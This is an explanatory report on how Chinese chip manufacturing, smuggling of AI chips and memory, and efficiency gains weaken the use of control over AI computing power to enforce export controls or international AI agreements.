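# How Chinese chips, smuggling and efficiency gains weaken control over AI computing power

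## Why control over AI chips could enforce an agreement, and what would weaken it

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, each packaged with its own fast memory. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the developers of the most capable models spread the work over tens of thousands of chips at once. Very few companies can make such chips, and the United States has relied on this to restrict what China can buy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that governments could use control over chips to enforce rules on AI itself, including agreements between states, such as a treaty whose members promise not to train models above a certain size.

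Enforcing an agreement through control over AI chips depends on the chips staying scarce and countable. China now makes its own AI chips, and smugglers bring in others. Chinese companies also buy some chips under licence and rent others abroad. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result.

### From design to data centre

Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. The largest designer, the Californian company Nvidia, accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing power shipped by the top five designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google shipped about a third as much as Nvidia, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei shipped much less. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Google sets the overall architecture of its chip, the TPU, while the US firm Broadcom does the physical design and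 places the orders with the factory.

The factory prints the design onto a disc of silicon by lithography. A machine projects the pattern with light onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching then cuts it into the material beneath. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades to develop. It sold only 300 new lithography systems of all kinds in 2025. ASML is not allowed to sell EUV machines to China, but Chinese factories still buy its DUV machines for older processes. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts China's share of the company's 2025 sales at 33% by unit.

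Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had 5.4%. These figures include cheap chips for household electronics, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced chips. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2020 TSMC did about 90% of foundry work at nodes of 10 nanometres and below.

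A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Leading AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies (single pieces of silicon) placed right beside the processor. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the US firm Micron 18%.

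Packaging joins the processor to the memory. According to the research group Epoch AI, processor dies and memory stacks usually sit together on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring provides thousands of short data paths. Packaging also lets a chip use more than one processor die, since a single die can cover only about 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large dies with eight stacks of memory. TSMC dominates packaging too, with a process it calls CoWoS.

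The finished chips go into servers, commonly eight to a machine or 72 to a rack. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of these, and Dell and Supermicro sell others under their own names. So many firms can do this work that this stage gives a government little control over the chips. Ownership is more concentrated once the chips reach data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

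A chokepoint is a production step that so few firms can perform that whoever controls them can restrict everyone downstream. EUV lithography, advanced foundry work, HBM and advanced packaging are all chokepoints, and the dominant firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The United States can restrict the foreign firms through its foreign direct product rules, which extend US export law to goods made abroad with US technology or software. Practically every advanced factory uses some American equipment, so the rules cover most of what those factories make.

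### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Control over chips could enforce an agreement only if AI progress depends heavily on computing power, and there is strong evidence that it does. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. Processor performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference mainly by spending more and buying more chips. They did so because more computing power produced better models. Studies of scaling laws, the statistical relations between a model's performance and the resources used to build it, find that basic measures of performance improve smoothly as training computing power grows.

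AI development depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these inputs to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. All the AI chips in the world together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But an owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also run ordinary servers, so a satellite image cannot show for certain whether anyone is training AI there. Developers might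 also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

Chips are excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Published data and algorithms are harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing and the copies can't be recalled. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A trained model is also a file that can be copied, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Control over chips therefore affects who can create a powerful model much more than who can use one after a leak or a public release.

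Inspectors can count chips, and every type has a known speed, memory capacity and connection bandwidth. Talent has only crude measures, such as citation counts. Chip production is also concentrated, and Sastry and colleagues stress that new suppliers can enter only slowly, though they add that the industry's structure could change and make chips less governable.

These developments weaken control in different ways. Chinese manufacturing makes the supply of chips less concentrated. Smuggling puts chips where no regulator has a record of them. Renting gets around limits on where chips can go, since the chips stay in a permitted country and only the customer's work crosses the border. Efficiency gains leave chips as visible and countable as before, but allow the same work to be done with a smaller, less conspicuous cluster.

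### Denial, bargaining pressure and verification

Governments can put control over chips to three uses, and a leak that ruins one of them may hardly matter to another.

Denial means keeping computing power from a rival, who has agreed to nothing. US policy towards China is the main example. Its chief steps up to the end of 2024 were these:

- **May 2019:** The Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending the company US goods and technology without a licence.
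- **2020:** The department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology, which cut the company off from TSMC.
- **October 2022:** New rules prohibited sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips there.
- **October 2023:** The department stopped exempting chips with slower chip-to-chip links, a feature Nvidia had used to design versions for China, and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, together with a measure of performance per area.
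- **December 2024:** Controls reached high-bandwidth memory sold separately from the processor, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

The controls have kept changing since, most recently with a rule of November 2026 on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The US interim rule on remote access to GPUs applies bargaining pressure on a small scale, by making access to chips conditional on the buyer's conduct. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes it. Operators that comply can keep buying chips. This pressure is weaker when buyers have good alternatives. A data centre company in Southeast Asia has no other source of chips of Nvidia's quality in quantity,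 whereas China can turn to Huawei for at least part of its needs. China can also apply pressure itself, and it answered the US controls by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking.

Verification lets the parties to an agreement check on one another, and it doesn't require any of them to go short of chips. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among the possible tools. If the members of a treaty had promised not to train any model above a set size, each would declare its chips and their locations, the registry would compare the declarations with the records of factories and sellers, and inspectors would visit the sites. Chips that left a factory but appear in no declaration would be a warning of cheating. The parties must also learn what the chips are doing without exposing one another's commercial and military secrets, and the methods for that remain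 immature.

Chips made in China and openly declared don't make an agreement harder to verify, though they completely defeat efforts to deny the country computing power. American chips kept in an unrecorded warehouse undermine both verification and denial.

### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and became the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2,000 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

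Converting chip counts to computing power can greatly change a comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In computing power, the estimates are 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, or about one to 26.

These figures measure theoretical peak processing speed. They leave out memory, the links between chips and software quality, which all affect how much of that speed a user gets. For example, Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor and therefore the same H100e rating, but one moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory and the other moves 4. The second is far better for work that depends on memory speed, such as producing a chatbot's answer word by word. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's less mature software makes its real disadvantage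 larger than the difference in H100e figures.

Estimates of computing power also depend on how chips are rated. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the American lead over China in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 or 49 times, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed. Both figures assume no exports to China and no smuggling. The number of chips is also uncertain because most companies do not publish it, and in most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data, the high estimate is about twice the low one.

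### Measuring how far control has weakened

Whether an agreement can hold depends on how much computing power is uncontrolled, how much a developer needs to build the capability the agreement would restrict, and how fast both amounts are changing.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which works out at around a million H100 equivalents. That figure understates what Chinese developers can use, because it omits smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. But it may greatly overstate what could escape a verified agreement, because China might declare most of those chips.

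For the second amount, a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, offers a reference point. It required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number of chips such a run needs follows from

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training).

If the developer achieves 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak, a plausible round figure, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 15,000 H100s. No publicly known model had passed that threshold when Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024. The largest known AI data centre now has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at the same 40% it could perform 10^26 operations in about a day. Some abilities require less computing power. The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations,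 a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and an agreement aimed at such models would have to police clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary server room.

How fast the supply of computing power and the need for it change often matters more than their current levels. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A country with a fixed stock of chips therefore falls behind the frontier quickly, which is the aim of denying it more. But an agreement that forbids a particular AI ability becomes harder to enforce by controlling chips, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach that ability.

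The safety margin, M, is the computing power needed for the forbidden ability divided by the amount outside control. If the uncontrolled amount grows by a factor of g each year and the need falls by a factor of e, the margin shrinks by a factor of g × e each year and is gone after ln M ÷ ln(g × e) years. For illustration, a margin of 100 would last about six and a half years if the uncontrolled amount doubled every year and methods did not improve. It would last about two and a half years if the need also fell to a third each year. The parties could respond by lowering the permitted size of training runs, but each reduction would bring smaller and more ordinary clusters under inspection.

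## Making AI processors without the most advanced lithography machines

SMIC makes nearly all of China's advanced processors, and it has never had an EUV machine. It prints its finest circuits with DUV machines, most of them from ASML, and overcomes the limits of their longer wavelength by patterning the same layer several times. Huawei already sells AI chips and uses phone processors that SMIC made this way. But the method takes a lot of machine time, ruins many chips and still depends on foreign equipment.

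### How DUV machines print lines finer than their limit

A factory builds up a chip in dozens of layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The hardest layers consist of closely spaced parallel lines, and engineers measure them by pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is about

pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k reflects how well the factory controls the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines, known as immersion machines, keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With light of 193 nanometres and a k of 0.28, the limit is about 80 nanometres. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 reaches about 33 nanometres even at an easier k of 0.4.

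SMIC needs lines as fine as those of the EUV machine. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis. SMIC makes this chip with N+3, its most advanced process. The fins, thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors, are about 32 nanometres apart. From their spacing, Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints a much coarser pattern and halves its pitch twice:

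1. The DUV machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart, and etching turns them into ridges.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin, even film and etches straight down, so that the film survives only on the side walls.
3. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves two walls behind, which gives twice as many lines, 64 nanometres apart.
4. It coats, etches and removes once more, which leaves lines 32 nanometres apart, and then etches this pattern into the silicon.

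Double patterning halves the pitch once, and quadruple patterning halves it twice. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wires as well, which has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, and double patterning for the two layers above. Both techniques produce only long stripes, so the factory has to expose the layer again with other masks to cut the stripes into separate wires.

Every extra exposure takes machine time. ASML's best immersion model processes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so it could complete a layer that needs three exposures on at most 110 wafers an hour. The coating and etching need additional machines. Successive patterns must also line up. The same ASML model can misplace a pattern by up to 2.5 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of SMIC's narrowest wires, and a cut in the wrong place can ruin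 a chip. SMIC does not publish its wafer costs, but Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is less mature and more expensive than N6, the TSMC process with the most similar density.

### Half the density of Nvidia's next chip

N+3 packs slightly more transistors into each square millimetre than N6, a process several generations old. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chip, packs in about twice as many. The figures below come from Ahmad and Wagner and from Epoch AI.

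| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Budget phone processors |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Huawei's Kirin 9030 and Ascend 950 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 138 | Probably Huawei's Ascend 970, late 2028 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 164 | Within about five years |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia's Rubin, 2026 |

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology, though some observers had taken it for a 5 nm process. It falls well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. SMIC would not match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process until N+4, and Ahmad and Wagner expect that step to be harder than the last one because more wire layers would probably need quadruple patterning. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

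### Why large chips suffer most from defects

Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, falls steeply as chips get larger. If defects land at random and any one of them kills a chip, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI works through an example with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. That yield implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An AI chip of 800 square millimetres, close to the size limit for a single die, would then have a yield of only 12%.

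Huawei's Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of a single large one. At the same defect density, 35% of these smaller dies would work. By testing each die first and joining only good ones, Huawei can get nearly three times as many processors from the same silicon. If it joined untested dies, the chance that both worked would be 35% of 35%, or 12%, the same as for a single large die. Real yields of large chips can be higher than the formula gives, because an AI chip contains many identical units and the designer can switch off a faulty one.

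The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At the defect density in the example, only 18% of dies that size would work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC would have to make far more of them than it did for the 910C, for which Huawei had another supplier.

### The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

Despite the 2020 US ban, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

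Huawei's output in those years depended heavily on this stock. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. These chips needed roughly two million dies. SMIC made some of them, but TSMC's stock could have supplied them all. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use it up this year. Huawei's past shipments are therefore a poor guide to what China can make without TSMC.

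TSMC may still be making other chips for Huawei without knowing it. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei used shell companies to get its newest server processor from TSMC's 5 nm lines, and probably its network switches too. Each chip TSMC makes this way frees capacity at SMIC for AI processors.

### How many advanced wafers China can make

SMIC does not publish its 7 nm capacity, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the forecast conservative. Newer estimates are lower. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's total output of such wafers at fewer than 20,000, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to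 50,000 a month, as Tom's Hardware reported, but its figure includes 28 nm and 22 nm chips, so the 7 nm share must be smaller. Part of the gap may come from comparing installed capacity with actual output, which is lower when a process is difficult, but 45,000 still looks too high for 2025.

Even 20,000 wafers a month would make a lot of AI chips. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, about 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and making that many 950s would take about 5,000 wafers a month. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than the supply of wafers does.

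Huawei isn't SMIC's only customer, however. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Phone processors are made on the same lines, and their small size makes them better business for SMIC while yields are poor. Across all its processes, SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

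China is adding factories. TrendForce (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that three plants for Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of that year. Together those plants could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is expected to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. The spread of these processes weakens sanctions that name only SMIC, and it would give inspectors verifying an agreement more factories to watch. Nikkei's sources described a national target of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, with a further 500,000 of capacity by 2030. The 2030 figure isn't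 credible given what China has built so far, because it would require a very large number of lithography machines that China can neither make nor freely buy.

### Foreign tools already in China

China's current chip factories use machines it bought abroad, many of them in a rush before new controls took effect. It imported about 180 DUV lithography machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier.

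Differences between countries' export controls made this stockpiling easier. When the United States announces a restriction, it often exempts Japanese and Dutch companies, whose own governments follow about six months later or not at all. Chinese chipmakers use the interval to order years' worth of equipment. The rules also depend on what a chipmaker says a factory will produce. Some SMIC sites may still buy ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine intended for ordinary chips but also capable of making 7 nm ones.

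Some sellers broke the rules outright. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay the US Department of Commerce about $252 million for unlicensed shipments to SMIC. In 2021 and 2022 it had sent SMIC ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, through its South Korean subsidiary. The penalty was about twice the value of the equipment, which should deter other large firms. But it came more than three years after the last shipment, and SMIC kept the machines.

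Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the United States and its allies still have some power over those already installed. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and two Chinese memory makers, or servicing the ones they own. Chinese factories have been preparing for this with independent engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware. These might keep many machines running for years, though probably with more breakdowns and less precise alignment, which matters most for multiple patterning.

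### Lithography machines made in China

On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Aishengna has taken over engineering teams from SMEE, the older state lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It had delivered its first five machines by the end of July, and chip factories were testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

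The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. Whether it can make such chips in volume depends on its speed and alignment accuracy, which nobody has published. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Many of the Chinese machine's critical parts come from Japan, so a new export rule could stop production. Late deliveries of those parts have already held down the 2026 total.

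Claims of independence from foreign parts should therefore be treated with caution. SMEE said in November 2026 that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the most advanced machine it was shipping in 2025 printed 90 nm-class features, far coarser than 7 nm chips require.

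Aishengna's machines could help SMIC before they are good enough for the finest layers. Ahmad and Wagner found that most of the upper wire layers in N+3 have pitches of 80 nanometres or more, which an immersion machine can print in one exposure. If SMIC moved those layers to Chinese machines, it could reserve its ASML machines for the difficult layers and make more 7 nm wafers with the same number of imported machines.

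EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The government runs the project and Huawei coordinates it. The team finished the machine in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers. They used some parts salvaged from older ASML machines. The prototype produces EUV light but has made no chips. According to Tom's Hardware, one Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines run at about 600. Weaker light makes each exposure take longer, so even a machine that printed perfectly would process few wafers.

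### Stacking processors instead of shrinking them

Huawei's long-term plan is to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking one processor die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The factory splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining their copper pads directly. Some signals then travel through a short vertical connection instead of a long horizontal wire, which saves time and power.

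Huawei is starting with phones, and for its first folded phone chip, in 2026, it reports 54% higher density, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. It expects to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. That comparison is generous, because Huawei divides the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one. Using the same method, Ahmad and Wagner calculate 460 million transistors per square millimetre for AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip of 2026, and 295 million for Huawei's 2031 goal.

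AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If a factory bonds whole wafers, it cannot discard the bad dies first, and a stack works only if both of its dies work. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, compared with about 12% of stacks of two 400 square millimetre dies and only 1% or 2% of stacks of two 800 square millimetre dies. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing dies and placing them one at a time, but bonding also causes failures. Heat is another difficulty, because an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps 10.

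China can buy most of the bonding equipment freely. Epoch AI lists these tools as outside export controls:

- wafer-to-wafer bonders, made by EV Group of Austria
- die-to-wafer bonders, from Besi of the Netherlands and Applied Materials
- machines for temporary bonding and alignment
- dicing machines, which cut wafers into dies
- inspection tools that check the alignment of the bond

Export controls cover the machines that fill the vertical connections through a die with metal, and some of those that etch the holes. Huawei can bond two layers with tools it is free to import, but the restricted machines become important if it wants three or more. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first six months of the year. The increase may reflect preparations for LogicFolding, although Chinese memory makers use similar bonding.

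### When each route could matter

The forecasts refer to different milestones, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from that.

| Route | Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028–2031 | UBS forecast |
| Chinese DUV | Large-scale production of 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| Chinese EUV | First chips from the prototype | 2028 or 2030 | Government target; Reuters' sources |
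| Chinese EUV | Large-scale production of 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |
| LogicFolding | First AI chip | 2030 | Huawei's plan |

TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports UBS's forecast that China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its dates on ASML's history and judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles the machines ASML had in 2007. From that point, ASML took eight years to build a DUV machine capable of 7 nm work, and TSMC took 11 years to sell chips made that way. The same pace would put China at this stage between 2033 and 2036. The wider range in the table comes from a second method, which counts from the start of each country's lithography effort. For EUV, the group compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped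 between 2006 and 2008, at least 12 years before TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips.

ASML's history is weak evidence of how quickly China could develop its own advanced lithography machines. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked for ASML. They can also hire its former staff and take its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines apart, and better AI could speed up simulation and software development. But ASML drew on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and it refined its machines inside the best chip factories. China's suppliers are weaker, and its chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines when they could get ASML's. A requirement that new factories buy at least half their equipment domestically should make chipmakers less reluctant to use Chinese machines.

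Aishengna's first deliveries do not change these dates much. Yuliangsheng was already aiming for mass production in 2027 when the AI Futures Project made its forecast, and 20 machines that year would roughly meet the plan. The early 2030s remain a reasonable earliest date for large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines. Until then, growth in China's AI chip production will depend mainly on ASML machines, and banning both their sale and servicing would slow it far more than banning sales alone.

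LogicFolding could raise the performance of Chinese chips sooner than EUV could, but Huawei's rivals are stacking processors too. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies from TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Huawei's first folded AI chip would follow two years later, with 5 to 7 nm-class transistors.

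## Memory supply and how many AI chips China can make by 2030

SMIC can make more processor dies for Huawei than Huawei can turn into finished AI chips, because most of those chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and China makes very little of it. Huawei has relied mainly on memory that Chinese companies bought abroad before the United States restricted its sale. That stock should run out in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to replace it.

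### How high-bandwidth memory works

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A chip stores them in its memory and has to move them to the processor before it can calculate with them. In the first stage of answering a question, called prefill, the chip can process all the question's words together, so it does many calculations with each parameter it fetches. In the second stage, decode, it produces the answer one word or part of a word at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each one. Decode therefore depends heavily on the speed of the memory. If a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters, a chip that moves 4 terabytes a second can go through them 40 times a second, while one that moves 1.6 terabytes a second can do so 16 times.

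HBM gets its speed from the thousands of short wires that link it to the processor. Its dies are DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Once a factory has printed the memory circuits on a wafer, it makes a stack in four steps:

1. It etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal, so that signals and power can pass vertically through each die.
2. It grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres.
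3. It cuts the wafer into dies and discards the faulty ones.
4. It piles up eight or more good dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

Thin dies crack and warp easily, and each extra layer adds another bond that could fail. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, about 35% of the dies for eight-layer stacks pass their tests and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If every layer carries the same risk, assembly yield would fall from 70% with eight layers to 59% with twelve.

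The generations of HBM, from oldest to newest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Each moves data faster than the one before.

### Why memory limits output more than processors do

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC's advanced lines could produce dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if they made nothing else. They expected CXMT to make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. Their figures for SMIC were probably too high, but even a tenth of that capacity would have produced dies for more 910Cs than CXMT could supply with memory.

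Huawei's chip designs also suggest that it is shorter of memory than of processors. The Ascend 950PR, the version of its 2026 chip with slower memory, is meant for prefill. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei is keeping its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for decode and training. If processors were the main shortage, Huawei would be unlikely to put so many of them into chips with slow memory. Chinese negotiators also asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks in 2025 but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

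Prices for Huawei's AI chips have risen sharply. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed the card would cost about $20,000. At the new price it costs almost as much as Nvidia's B300, which is nearly seven times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000, according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Since the 950PR apparently contains no HBM, either ordinary memory must be getting more expensive too, or buyers are competing for any AI chip they can find.

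### The 13 million stacks bought before the controls

The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. The press had been reporting on the plans for months, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought about 13 million stacks in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had won little business from Western AI chip designers and wanted other customers.

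An Ascend 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of the assemblies failed, those chips used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

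Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, which does not fit the 950DT, so Huawei will probably keep making the older 910C until these stacks run out.

### Smuggled memory

Some HBM has reached China since the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues alleged that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied it attached to non-working chips. They believed this trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it. But Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3, often through their foreign offices or through partners in third countries. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished AI chips. Chinese firms can then remove the memory and attach it to their own processors.

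Nobody has measured how much HBM is smuggled, and Epoch AI describes its own estimate, the best known, as highly speculative. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish, counted everything above the usual level as income from smuggled HBM, converted it to gigabytes at $15 each, and assumed that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. That would give Huawei enough memory for about 150,000 extra 910Cs from HBM smuggled in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs from HBM smuggled in 2026.

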